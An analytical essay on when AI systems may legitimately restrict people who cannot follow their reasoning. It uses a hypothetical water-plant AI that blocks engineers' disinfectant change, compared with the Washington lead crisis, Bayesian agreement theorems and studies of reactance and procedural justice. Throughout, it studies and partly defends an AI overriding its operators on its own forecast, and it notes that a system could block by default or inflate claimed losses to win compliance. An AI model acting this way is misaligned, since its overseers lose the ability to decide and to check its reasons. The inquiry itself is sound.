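# Restrictions Imposed by AI Systems on People Who Cannot Follow Their Reasons: Legitimacy and Acceptance

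## What it means for an AI system to restrict a person who knows less

AI systems now limit what people can do when, for example, a chatbot declines a request, a platform takes down a video, or a leased car stops working after a missed payment. A *restriction* is anything an AI system does that removes or blocks an option a person would otherwise have. Many restrictions are easy to understand, even for people who dislike them. Others are harder to understand because the system can predict consequences that the person cannot, and has no way to make its reasons clear. A lasting gap of this kind in knowledge or reasoning ability is an *epistemic asymmetry*. It raises two questions that people often confuse: the psychological question of whether people will accept such restrictions, and the moral question of whether anyone has the right to impose them.

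### A block at the waterworks

Suppose a city's water utility disinfects its water with chlorine, which reacts with organic matter and forms by-products that may cause cancer. To meet a legal limit on these by-products, the engineers want to switch to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia that forms fewer of them. Their plan is sound, but the AI system that runs the plant blocks it. The system forecasts that chloramine would alter something inside the pipes and that people would be harmed. The forecast depends on so many interacting readings that the system cannot display it in a way the engineers can follow.

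The plant and its AI system are invented, but the chemistry is real. The US Army Corps of Engineers made the same switch on 1 November 2000 at the Washington Aqueduct, which supplies Washington, D.C. The aqueduct's general manager, Thomas Jacobus, told The Washington Times (2004) that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had cut the permitted level of by-products from 100 to 80 parts per billion, and that the aqueduct had to comply. Lead then began to enter the tap water of houses connected to the water main by lead pipes. *Out of Plumb* (Renner, 2009) cites monitoring records in which more than 4,000 homes exceeded 15 parts per billion, the level at which utilities must act. A few homes and one school exceeded 5,000 parts per billion.

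The cause took years to work out. EPA's *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water* (2007) gives the likely sequence. In the mid-1990s the aqueduct raised its chlorine dose to control bacteria. The extra chlorine probably turned the crust inside the lead pipes into lead dioxide, which dissolves poorly. The federal lead rule was based on a crust of other lead compounds, which dissolve more readily when the water's pH is low or unsteady, as Washington's was. The chlorine had therefore been protecting the pipes unintentionally. Once it was gone, the crust probably changed to the more soluble kind and released lead into the water. The aqueduct went back to chlorine for five weeks in the spring of 2004, and EPA's *Changes in Lead Levels during Annual Switch to Free Chlorine* records lead levels up to ten times lower at closely sampled houses.

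There was some evidence of the problem before Washington switched to chloramine in 2000. *Free Chlorine Can Inhibit Lead Solder Corrosion via Electrochemical Reversal* recounts a 1980s pilot study in Portland, Oregon, that found less than a tenth as much lead release with chlorine as with chloramine. Jacobus therefore overstated slightly in saying that nothing in the literature had pointed to the problem. Adler (2004), in *Lead*, reports much the same claim from an official of the city's water authority, who added that the EPA had approved the switch. But Portland has no lead service pipes, and its lead came from solder, so an engineer in Washington could easily have thought the result irrelevant. EPA also blames a combination of factors and does not expect every system with lead in it to fail in this way. An AI system that blocked the switch in 2000 would have been right about the lead in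 Washington but might have been wrong in the next city, and the engineers in either place could not have told whether it was right.

### Forms and sources of restriction

The plant's system could restrict the engineers in several ways. It could *refuse to help* with the new dosing schedule, leaving them to work it out themselves. It could *remove the option* of chloramine from the control panel. If an engineer opened the ammonia feed by hand, it could *override the act* by closing the valve. Or it could *issue a binding rule* that nobody may change the disinfectant while lead pipes remain in the ground, without physically preventing the change.

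How much a refusal restricts a person depends on what else they can do. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) collects ten examples of machines that do not carry out an order, some of which are not restrictions. A household robot that fails to fetch a sandwich because its battery is flat takes no option away, since it could not have fetched one. A robot guide dog that will not cross on green because a driver is running the red light blocks something its owner was about to do. Chatbots fall in between. An engineer who can write a schedule herself loses only some time when a chatbot declines to write it, but a user who cannot draw goes without the picture when an image generator will not depict a celebrity. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, regards such refusals as a way of governing users, even where the company describes them as safety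 measures.

Lazar uses the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's term "technological management" for making unwanted behaviour technically impossible instead of punishing it. Meta, for example, put a four-foot boundary around each avatar in its virtual world to prevent harassment, so it never has to forbid anyone to come closer. People who meet a restriction like this may not notice that somebody made a decision they could dispute. A binding rule, by contrast, has an effect only if people obey it, so it depends far more than a technical barrier does on their having a reason to obey.

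A restriction can come from the developer's own decision. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, points to the "constitutions" and guardrails that makers of large models use to settle in advance what those models will do for users everywhere. A restriction can also come from a public mandate. Renner reports that since a rule change in late 2007, American water companies must ask their oversight agency, usually the state, to approve any significant change in treatment. A state could in principle use an AI system for part of that review.

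The remaining possibility is that the system acts on its own judgment. Lazar proposes a rough test for when a system itself holds power rather than serving as someone's tool: it can substantially affect people, it could have done otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls it. He thinks ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases, but the companies that train these models can also retrain or withdraw them, which seems to count as control.

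In practice, a restriction can come from several of these sources at once. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) describes how governments left platforms to enforce online copyright. The platforms then built filters that block more than the law requires, because over-blocking reduces their costs and their exposure to liability. They are in effect rewriting a public law. Similarly, a restriction at the waterworks could easily depend on a board that lets the system hold back dangerous changes, a developer that trained it to put consumers' health first, and the system's own finding about the particular change.

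### What, how and who

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options or attitudes of people who cannot do the same to you. Such power can do a great deal of good, but he thinks it still needs justification because it exposes people to wrongful interference, sets some above others, and takes shared decisions away from the group. He judges it by *what* it is used for, *how* it is used, and *who* uses it.

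At the waterworks the "what" looks easy. Keeping lead out of drinking water is a good end, provided that the forecast is right.

The "how" is more demanding. Lazar requires that power reach no further than its end needs, that it follow clear rules which people know in advance, that it treat like cases alike, that a person facing an adverse decision can see the evidence and answer it, and that somebody can hold the powerful to account. A flat ban on chloramine would do badly on the first requirement. Washington kept chloramine and in August 2004 began adding orthophosphate, which coats the inside of the pipes. The city's utility, DC Water, credits orthophosphate with lowering lead levels. A block that lifted once the engineers added it would have restricted them less than a flat ban. It would also have let the city reduce by-products, which EPA estimated fell by 47 per cent after the switch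 to chloramine.

On the question of who may govern, Lazar holds that the right to govern people must come from those people, through democratic authorisation. He says people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, just because he is a dictator. Some philosophers disagree and think that using power well is enough to give someone the right to hold it.

A restriction has *legitimacy* when someone with the right to impose it does so in the right way, which joins Lazar's "how" and "who". *Authority* is a right to decide for others that makes the directive itself a reason for them to comply. Lazar imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables by a secret draw and keeps no record. One of them tells you to pick up litter that you did not drop. If he had authority, his order would give you some reason to do it. Since nobody can establish that he has it, Lazar concludes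 that the town has failed to give him any. From cases like this, Lazar derives a duty of the powerful to explain themselves. An AI system that tells engineers "no chloramine" is in the constable's position until they can find out who empowered it.

People *accept* a restriction when they comply with it or believe that it is legitimate. Abiri, following the sociologists Max Weber and David Beetham, uses the word "legitimacy" for that belief, so Abiri's claim about legitimacy is, in this report's terms, that good performance does not secure acceptance. Social media gave far more people the means to speak and organise, and the public still disputed the right of a handful of firms to set the rules. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) makes a parallel claim about moral standing. A benefits system could classify claims correctly and still lack legitimacy in this moral sense if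 claimants had no meaningful way to challenge the rule.

People may accept an illegitimate restriction or reject a legitimate one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple designed the Bluetooth protocol that contact-tracing apps needed to work properly on most phones. They chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but ruled out combining the apps with manual tracing. Anyone who wanted a working app complied, largely because there was no alternative. Lazar argues that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic states, whether or not the companies had weighed privacy against health correctly. If he is right, the restriction was illegitimate even though it was accepted.

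In a hypothetical reverse case, a state agency turns down a utility's change of treatment under the 2007 approval rule. The rule is public, the agency has a legal mandate, and the utility can appeal. The manager thinks the agency is wrong, tells the newspapers so, and looks for a way around the decision. On most views of public authority, his defiance does not make the refusal less legitimate.

### Secrecy, missing tools and incomprehensibility

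The engineers' complaint is that they cannot see why the system stopped them. That can happen for quite different reasons.

A person may not know the grounds for a restriction because somebody is keeping them secret. The standard example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, recalls that in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing but required warnings about its limitations. The developer treated the program's workings as a trade secret, and the court could not compel disclosure. But the model is a simple statistical one, which anyone with the formula could have followed.

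Reasons can also be hidden when nobody is withholding them, because people lack the tools to find them in the model. Lazar explains that a modern model weighs billions of relations between variables, and its outputs can jump where a person would expect a smooth change. Its developers can inspect every number in it and still not know why it made a given decision. Secrecy and missing tools are both forms of *opacity*, in which the reasons are hidden but disclosure or better research could reveal them.

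With *incomprehensibility*, by contrast, people have full access to the reasoning, but it exceeds what a human mind can follow. Rost contrasts this with a judge's 200-page opinion, which is hard to read but which a diligent reader can follow because judge and reader think in broadly the same way. When the reasoning depends on operations that no human can perform, neither diligence nor a tool that merely displays the reasoning helps.

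The true explanation in Washington was comprehensible and fits in a paragraph, but in 2000 nobody had found it. If the plant's system had based its forecast on lead dioxide, it could have told the engineers, and they could have scraped a pipe to check. The system's reasons are incomprehensible only if they have no such short explanation. The engineers can't tell the difference, because a failed explanation could equally well mean that the tool needed to explain the reasons is missing or that the engineers are unable to understand them.

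Both kinds of opacity are common in 2026. Abiri describes firms that withhold model internals, training data and prompts under trade-secret law. On the technical side, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes explanation methods, including monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers, as often unreliable and failing to capture the reasons for an output. Rost adds that interpretability researchers can now identify individual features inside commercial models, but that this does not explain the models' decisions.

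Incomprehensibility, by contrast, is what Rost expects of a hypothetical system that substantially outperforms every human and institution across a broad range of the matters that governments deal with. Such a system would lose its advantage if it had to reason only in ways that people can follow. Lazar writes of machine-learning patterns too complex for human analysts to comprehend, so incomprehensibility has arguably already arrived, but it matters less for most present restrictions than it seems. When a system blocks an upload or declines a prompt, it usually applies a rule that the user would understand if the company stated it. The user doesn't know which rule it was or what triggered it. No one appears to have documented a case in which a restriction's full grounds were disclosed and everyone who studied them failed to understand them.

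A restriction based on a forecast, like the one at the waterworks, comes closer to a radical asymmetry. Rost calls an asymmetry radical once the overseers can no longer evaluate the system independently. A large enough lead in pipe chemistry would create one, even if the system were not better at everything.

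## How unequal knowledge produces disagreement

An AI system and the person it restricts can reach opposite conclusions even when neither has made a mistake and both want the same outcome. The following example uses invented numbers for the waterworks.

### One warning sign, two conclusions

Suppose switching to chloramine would bring the city a benefit of 1 unit, and any serious harm that followed would be a loss of 50 units. The switch is then worth making if the probability of harm is below 1 in 50, or 2 per cent. The engineer estimates the probability at 1 per cent, which gives an expected gain of 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units, so she wants to go ahead.

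The AI system starts from the same 1 per cent, but it can also detect a warning sign in the plant's readings. The sign always appears when harm is coming, and 5 per cent of the time when it is not. Today it has appeared. In 10,000 such switches, harm is coming in 100, and all 100 show the sign. Of the other 9,900, 5 per cent also show it, giving 495 false alarms. Harm therefore follows in 100 of the 595 cases with a sign, or about 17 per cent. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. The expected result is now a loss of about 7.4, so the system blocks the switch.

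Both calculations are correct given the information behind them, and both use the same values. If the engineer could read the sign, she would also get 17 per cent and call off the switch.

Five out of six of these blocks are false alarms, in which the switch would have done no harm. An engineer who says "this would probably have been fine" is right, but the system is still right to block, because the harm, when it occurs, is fifty times as large as the gain from a switch. Two people can easily argue about this for a long time without noticing that their claims are compatible.

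### Agreeing without giving reasons

The engineer cannot read the sign, and the system cannot explain its forecast to her, so her only evidence is the block. If she is sure that the system started from the same 1 per cent estimate as she did, has the same goals and blocks only when the evidence calls for it, she can conclude that only the sign could have caused the block. She can then raise her estimate to 17 per cent without knowing what the sign is.

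In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved a general theorem of this kind. Two people who revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule must assign the same probability to an event, even if they have different information, when two conditions hold. First, they have a *common prior*, which means that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Second, their current probabilities for the event are *common knowledge*, which means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

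The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that both people know, in this unending sense, to contain the true one. The first person sorts this set into groups of situations she cannot tell apart. Since her figure is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group, so it is also the average over the whole set. The second person sorts the set differently, but his figure must also equal the average over it. Because they share a prior, that average is the same for both, so their figures must be equal.

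Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the other's estimate. Aumann describes a case with four equally likely situations in which one person puts the probability of an event at 1/2 and the other puts it at 1/3. Each knows the other's estimate, but both are justified in keeping their own because one of them cannot be sure that the other knows his. Aumann writes that telling each other their estimates would make them common knowledge, provided that the two trust each other.

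Two people may need to exchange estimates more than once to reach agreement. In Aumann's illustration, two people who know nothing about a coin's bias each toss it in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other gets tails and says 1/3. If both know that each made a single toss, they settle on 1/2 at once. But someone who made four tosses and got three heads would also say 2/3. When neither knows how many tosses the other made, they have to keep exchanging revised estimates. An engineer with her own test results has the same difficulty when the system displays "17 per cent", because she cannot tell from the figure alone how much evidence it rests on.

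Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the two people have a common prior and each can distinguish only finitely many cases. They also showed that, for any number of rounds, there are examples in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures until the last round and then agree. The two still learn from the repetition, because each unchanged figure rules out the cases in which the speaker would have changed it.

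*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that two perfectly rational people could produce any finite series of stated probabilities, unless one claims certainty and the other fails to agree at once. In one of its examples, an expert says 3/4 every time, while the other party says 1/4 twice and then 3/4. So even if the engineer and the system contradict each other all week in the plant's log, that does not prove that either is dishonest or irrational.

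A guarantee of eventual agreement is of little practical use if the exchange can go on indefinitely. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that two people with a common prior need at most 1/(δε²) messages to agree within a margin ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however much each of them knows. While the probability that they disagree by more than ε exceeds δ, each message raises the average square of their estimates by more than δε², and that average cannot exceed 1. For a margin of ten percentage points and a probability of 90 per cent, the limit is 1,000 messages. For a margin of one point, which is closer to what a 2 per cent threshold calls for, it is 100,000. That is too many for any engineer to exchange in practice, though these are upper limits and many cases need far fewer.

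Disagreement is easiest to resolve in the most unequal case. If the engineer knows that the system has all her information and more, she should adopt its figure after one message. The expert in the 2023 example needs several rounds because the other party does not know at the start that the expert has nothing to learn from him. Real conversations are far from this, as an example from Aaronson shows. Bob puts the chance of some event at 5 per cent, and Alice puts it at 90. If they met the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect Bob to move to 90 on average, rather than just a few points out of politeness.

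A block without an explanation also carries less information than a probability. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies parties who tell each other only which action they expect to be best. They can still reach agreement, but they may need arbitrarily many messages even on simple problems. The value of what they agree on also falls exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

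Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the engineer and the system are right. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives a counterexample that carries over to the plant. Suppose that harm follows if exactly one of two conditions holds, that each condition is as likely as not, and that the engineer can observe one and the system the other. Whatever they observe, both put the chance of harm at 50 per cent. They agree from the start, but they would learn whether harm will follow if they shared their observations. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare, because different evidence almost always produces different figures, which then reveal the evidence. But the example shows that reasons are useful for getting the right answer even where people can agree without them.

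Unequal knowledge therefore cannot by itself sustain a disagreement about a restriction. Honest parties with a common prior can agree without sharing their reasons, even if one of them could not understand those reasons. If the engineer has heard the system's figure, has had time to respond and still rejects the block, she distrusts the system, started from a different prior or wants something different. She may also be reasoning badly, or think that the system is. Aumann mentioned the systematic biases that psychologists had begun to document.

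### How much distrust it takes

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a probability *d* that the system would block the switch whatever the evidence. Its developer might fear lawsuits, for instance, or the software might be faulty. Otherwise it blocks only when it detects the sign. If harm is coming, the system blocks either way. If no harm is coming, it blocks with probability *d* + 0.05(1 − *d*). By Bayes' rule, her probability of harm after a block is

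0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × [*d* + 0.05(1 − *d*)]).

She should go ahead if this is below 2 per cent. It equals 2 per cent when the whole denominator is 0.5, which makes the square bracket 0.49/0.99, or about 0.495. The bracket simplifies to 0.05 + 0.95*d*, so *d* is 0.445/0.95, or about 0.47. She can rationally ignore the block if she thinks there is more than a 47 per cent chance that the system would have blocked regardless.

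| Probability that the system blocks regardless | Probability of harm after a block | Expected result of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8% | −7.4 |
| 10% | 6.5% | −2.3 |
| 30% | 2.9% | −0.5 |
| 47% | 2.0% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.6% | +0.2 |
| 100% | 1.0% | +0.5 |

In the second row, the engineer starts with only 10 per cent suspicion. Because genuine warnings are rare, she should conclude after the block that it was probably automatic (the chance is about 65 per cent). She should still call off the switch, because the remaining chance of a genuine warning is too serious to ignore. Believing that a block is probably automatic is therefore not a sufficient reason to override it.

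The 47 per cent threshold depends on the size of the loss from harm. If the loss were 20, the engineer could ignore the block once her suspicion passed about 15 per cent, but if it were 90, her suspicion would have to pass about 89 per cent. This is sensible when she knows the size of the loss from another source. If she has to rely on the system for that figure too, the argument becomes dangerous, because a dishonest system could get her to comply by claiming a larger loss.

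Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give this way of modelling distrust a more general foundation. They start from conditions that together characterise Bayesian reasoning and drop only the one that expresses complete trust in the source. A person who meets the remaining conditions reasons as if the message came from the source as described with probability τ, and from some other source with probability 1 − τ. If τ is 1 − *d* and the other source always blocks, their formula becomes the one above.

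In Noor and Yang's model, a message's rarity affects how much a suspicious reader believes it, but makes no difference to someone who trusts completely. An email from a colleague asking for money is so improbable that the reader suspects a scam. Similarly, suppose the sign were ten times rarer, appearing in 10 per cent of harmful cases and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. An engineer with complete trust would still put the probability of harm at 17 per cent. One with 10 per cent suspicion would put it at 1.8 per cent instead of 6.5, and would go ahead. Some suspicion seems to be normal. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu in which 95 per cent of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident about how their information had been generated.

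If the engineer distrusts the system, she needs evidence about the system, not a better explanation of the chemistry. One approval is enough to show that it does not block everything. But if she fears only that it blocks every change of disinfectant, its approvals of new pumps are irrelevant. Blocks are hard to use as evidence, because when people heed one, nobody finds out whether the harm would have happened.

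Disagreement can also increase distrust. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) models scientists who treat a colleague's evidence as less reliable the further the colleague's beliefs are from their own. In one version, they ignore distant colleagues altogether. An engineer who judged the system this way would trust it least where they disagreed, which is where she could learn from it. Hsiaw and Cheng's *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement* models people who learn about an expert's credibility and the subject at the same time, and who read too much into what they see. The model predicts that first impressions of credibility cause long-lasting disagreement and that too little trust is hard to repair. These models show how distrust and disagreement could reinforce each other, but not how often this happens.

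### Different priors

If the engineer trusts the system completely and sees the sign herself, but starts from a probability of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the sign raises her probability to 1.96 per cent. That is just under the threshold, so she goes ahead. She and the system have the same evidence and values but still disagree about what to do.

If her 0.1 per cent came from a career of uneventful treatment changes, it reflects information that she can pass on. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that all differences in probability should come from differences in information, since people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different figures. Aaronson disagrees, although his own result makes the common prior look more powerful. His example is children at Sunday school, who are acquiring a prior over the world's religions rather than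 updating a shared one. He also thinks that different priors are a large part of what makes two people different people.

The assumption is even harder to defend for an engineer and an AI system. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) argues that an AI cannot be expected to share a prior with every person on every task, and that even two humans are unlikely to. He therefore drops the assumption and asks how many messages a human and an AI need to reach agreement. They can still agree with high probability, but his bound on the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of possible situations, while Aaronson's did not. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a water system allow about a billion situations. Nayebi's agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, and he finds that realistic limits make agreement considerably harder to reach.

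More evidence would normally reduce the disagreement. A second, independent sign of the same kind would raise the engineer's estimate from 1.96 to about 29 per cent, and her low starting point would hardly matter any more. In the standard results on learning, people who see endless evidence end up with the same beliefs, provided they know how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that even minute uncertainty about these probabilities can leave substantial disagreement after infinitely many observations. An engineer who cannot follow how the system reads its sensors has more than minute uncertainty about what its warnings mean, so further warnings of the same kind may persuade her less than one lead measurement of her own.

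### Different values that look like different facts

Aumann's theorem concerns probabilities, and two people who agree on every probability may still want different things. Suppose an engineer accepts the 17 per cent but rates the harm at 5 instead of 50. She expects a gain of about 0.16 from the switch, and would expect some gain at any rating below about 6. No evidence about the pipes would change her mind, since she already agrees with the system about them.

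Such disagreements are easy to mistake for factual ones. A message of "unsafe" from the system combines a forecast of 17 per cent with a judgment that harm would be fifty times as bad as the switch is good, yet it reads like a finding about the water. Chemistry supports only the forecast. At a real plant, the judgment would include comparing chlorine's by-products with lead, and no measurement can settle how much of one risk to accept for less of the other. People also present disagreements about values as factual ones. An engineer who minds the harm less than the system's developer does may say that she doesn't believe the forecast, because that sounds more professional.

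Asking each side separately how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be shows whether they disagree about facts or values. If they give different probabilities, they disagree about facts, and evidence, honesty or a longer exchange may resolve it. If they give the same probability but still draw opposite conclusions, they disagree about values. They can then bargain, one side can change its mind about what matters, or somebody has to decide whose values count, which is a question of legitimacy that a better forecast cannot answer.

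A hidden difference in values also makes it unreliable to infer the sign from the block. Suppose that the developer loses 2 units through complaints and legal risk from any change of treatment, harmless or not, and that the system counts this loss as its own. A harmless switch is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the system blocks every time. An engineer who assumed that the system shared her values would infer a sign that may not be there. Suspicion about the system's values therefore gives her another reason to set *d* high. Economic models of biased advice cover intermediate cases, where the adviser's aims differ only somewhat from those of the person advised.

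### Consequences that people have no concept for

So far the engineer has known what "harm" refers to. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (Conitzer) raises the problem that a superintelligent AI would have options that human concepts do not fit. Conitzer cannot give direct examples, since any option he could describe would be one humans can think of. Instead he writes the memoirs of imaginary humans who serve ants.

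In one memoir, the humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they breed anteaters on vast farms to kill them. The ants would be horrified, but they have no way to grasp what an anteater farm is, even afterwards. In another, a fungus is destroying the colonies, and the humans may act only in ways that ants can recognise. They turn infected ants away from the colony and keep the other ants away from them. An antifungal drug is forbidden because it is too far beyond what the ants could understand, and many colonies collapse.

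Conitzer discusses how people could sensibly instruct such an AI, not what it may forbid them. But turning the ants back is a restriction, and it shows how one could look to those who cannot understand the reasons for it. The ant notices that something is blocking its way, but it has no concept of infection, so it could not understand even a perfectly honest explanation.

People can understand a consequence without knowing the mechanism behind it. In 2000 the engineers in Washington did not know that lead dioxide was protecting their pipes, but they knew what lead in drinking water was. If a system had warned them of a 17 per cent chance of lead at the tap, they would have had a probability and a harm whose size they could estimate, even without knowing the mechanism. The case is harder when an engineer has no concept of the consequence itself. She then has no prior for it, so Aumann's theorem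 does not apply, and she cannot say whether to count it as a loss of 50 or of nothing.

When people cannot conceive of a consequence, someone else has to judge how bad it would be for them. Conitzer's last memoir describes a council of humans that tries to work out what ants would want if they could comprehend what humans comprehend. Its members have many rival theories, and Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaning, because ants that understood such things would no longer be the same creatures. If the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would still be following its own view of what is good for ants. Similarly, an AI system that blocked an action because of a consequence no human could conceive of would be relying on its own judgment of what matters to people, as well as on its forecast.

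The likelihood of such cases is uncertain. Conitzer considers the reply that people can learn anything significant with enough time and help from AI, but he does not see how anyone could be confident of this. He points to quantum physics, which people still find hard to grasp intuitively after a century. The example only partly supports him, since physicists predict and use quantum effects without grasping them intuitively. He also acknowledges that many researchers who work on controlling AI may have more modest systems in mind, and that the comparison with ants does not apply to those systems.

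Teaching people the missing concept removes the disagreement if they can learn it. If they cannot, the system may still be able to translate part of the consequence into harms they know, such as illness or death, and the engineer can then weigh that part as she would weigh the harms of lead. For the part it cannot translate, more evidence or proof of the system's honesty would not be enough. She would have to trust its judgment of what is good for her, which asks much more of her than trusting a forecast.

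## Why people reject or accept restrictions set by machines

Based on the numbers used earlier, an engineer with moderate trust in the waterworks' system should heed a block she cannot check. People do not always follow such calculations, and psychologists have two well-known explanations for how they react when somebody stops them.

*Reactance* is the urge to recover a freedom that somebody has threatened or taken away. The psychologist Jack Brehm, who proposed the idea in 1966, argued that threatening an option makes it more attractive. If he is right, the engineers would want chloramine more after the block than before, even if they did not dispute the forecast.

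*Procedural justice* is the perceived fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from what it decides. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) summarises the best-known findings, by the psychologist Tom Tyler. People who thought the process was fair were willing to comply with the law even when a decision went against them, and a chance to be heard helped make the process seem fair.

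These explanations imply different remedies. If reactance is the main problem, the system should leave people as many options as it safely can. If people mainly resent unfair treatment, a proper hearing might persuade the engineers to accept the block even though they never get chloramine back.

### Losing a choice

In most experiments, participants only read about a machine's decision. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had a simulated AI take options away from people while they worked. They paid 280 people online to oversee a delivery drone and kept the data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of simulated flights, all of which ended in trouble such as strong wind, a low battery or a broken propeller. After each video, the participant had seven seconds to choose among six actions, such as flying higher or landing at once.

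One group could press all six buttons. For the other groups, the AI greyed out and disabled all but four, two or one. In each of the first nine rounds, exactly one button would save the drone, and the AI never disabled it. Participants with a single button could press it or let the drone crash. In the tenth round, every button led to a crash.

Participants rated statements about their work on a seven-point scale after rounds 1, 5, 9 and 10. Those with one button felt less autonomous than every other group, and they found the task less meaningful than those with two or six. They also decided faster and far more accurately, which was inevitable because the AI was always right. Faas and colleagues give test statistics instead of standardised effect sizes, but converting the statistics shows that the number of buttons accounts for roughly 14 per cent of the variation in people's rank on felt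 autonomy, 6 per cent for meaningfulness and 47 per cent for accuracy.

The effects on feelings grew over time. After the first round, people with six buttons rated their autonomy 0.45 points higher than people with one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. After the ninth round, the gap was 0.88 points. The gap in meaningfulness grew from 0.31 to 0.71. Motivation did not differ detectably between the groups, but participants used the system for only about ten minutes, and boredom with a pointless job may take longer to set in.

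Two buttons were about as good as six, and having fewer choices bothered people much less than having none. At the waterworks, a system that forbids chloramine but lets the engineers choose among other ways of reducing by-products should therefore cause less resentment than one that dictates the whole treatment.

This result warrants caution, partly because one of the two autonomy statements said that the available actions were so restrictive that participants could hardly make their own decisions. A participant who had only one working button and agreed was partly describing the screen. The finding on meaningfulness is more convincing because those statements do not mention options. Participants were also novices with nothing at stake and no particular reason to want a greyed-out action. The experiment is therefore a good test of losing choice in general, but it does not test Brehm's claim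 that a forbidden option becomes more attractive.

Among participants with at least two buttons, those who felt more autonomous also chose more accurately, by about five percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. Feeling autonomous may have improved their choices, but doing well could just as easily have made them feel in control, because they learned after every round whether they had saved the drone.

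Other studies that Faas and colleagues review have consistent findings about autonomy but mixed findings about motivation. De Vreede and colleagues found that people whose AI support was always on felt less autonomous, but performed better, than people who chose each time whether to see it. Passalacqua and colleagues trained people for an assembly task and found that automating the choice of action reduced both their autonomy and their motivation. Strich and colleagues studied loan officers whose main job had become entering data into an AI system and telling applicants its decisions. The officers began manipulating the data to regain influence over the decisions. This looks very much like reactance, although an officer who thought the system was wrong about a customer might have done the same.

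A little control may be enough to make people more accepting of an algorithm. In the forecasting experiments reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants were much more willing to rely on an algorithm they knew to be imperfect if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. They were free to ignore the algorithm, so the result applies to restrictions only by analogy. Engineers can't slightly adjust a valve that the system holds shut, as they could a forecast. The nearest equivalent would be to let them decide the details of a block, such as when the system must review it.

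Faas and colleagues point out that if people feel autonomous as soon as they have some choice, a designer can keep them content with choices that make no practical difference. The engineers might accept a block more readily because the control panel offered them two equivalent alternatives to chloramine. Their acceptance would then not show whether anyone had the right to block them.

### Being heard and being informed

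Companies and regulators usually try to make automated decisions acceptable through procedures such as telling people that a program made the decision, commissioning audits and impact assessments, appointing a human overseer, or offering an appeal. Martin and Waldman compared these measures in nine online surveys of between 384 and 538 Americans each. Each respondent read 20 to 30 short descriptions of a company's decision, such as which songs to suggest, whether to take down a video, whom to hire or whether to pay an insurance claim. They used a slider, scored from −100 to +100 with the numbers hidden, to show how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate. Martin and Waldman varied the details of the descriptions at random so that they could estimate the effect of each detail separately.

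Most of the procedures achieved little. In the survey that described only the decision and the procedure, an appeal to a review board scored 4.5 points higher than a notice alone. An audit scored 3 points lower than the notice, and human oversight and an impact assessment each scored about 6.5 points lower. When the descriptions also included the outcome, the appeal's advantage over the notice rose to about 8 points and the audit scored slightly above the notice, but the impact assessment still scored below it. This surprised Martin and Waldman, who had expected stronger procedures to do better. Perhaps people who are told that a company has assessed its program's impact start to wonder what that impact is.

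The appeal mattered most after a bad outcome. The table gives average ratings for decisions with and without an appeal, including decisions that turned out to depend partly on the person's race.

| Decision | No appeal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33 | 36 |
| Bad outcome | −4 | 18 |
| Good outcome, race used | −34 | −25 |
| Bad outcome, race used | −44 | −33 |

The 22-point gain in the second row probably overstates the effect of an appeal, because it compares two surveys with different respondents. The 8-point advantage over a notice is a safer estimate because it comes from a single survey. By either estimate, the appeal narrowed the gap between bad and good outcomes but did not close it.

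No procedure made up for the use of race, and even a good outcome with a right of appeal scored −25. In the survey that added such factors to a bare description of the decision, race lowered the rating by about 47 points and, more surprisingly, the day of the week lowered it by about 35.

The day of the week seems irrelevant to hiring, but it could be a sound input at a waterworks, where demand varies over the week and affects how long water stands in the pipes. A system whose reasoning people cannot follow might list many such inputs if it accurately reported what its forecast depended on. If the engineers reacted as these respondents did, a true but strange-looking reason could make them less willing to accept the block than no reason at all.

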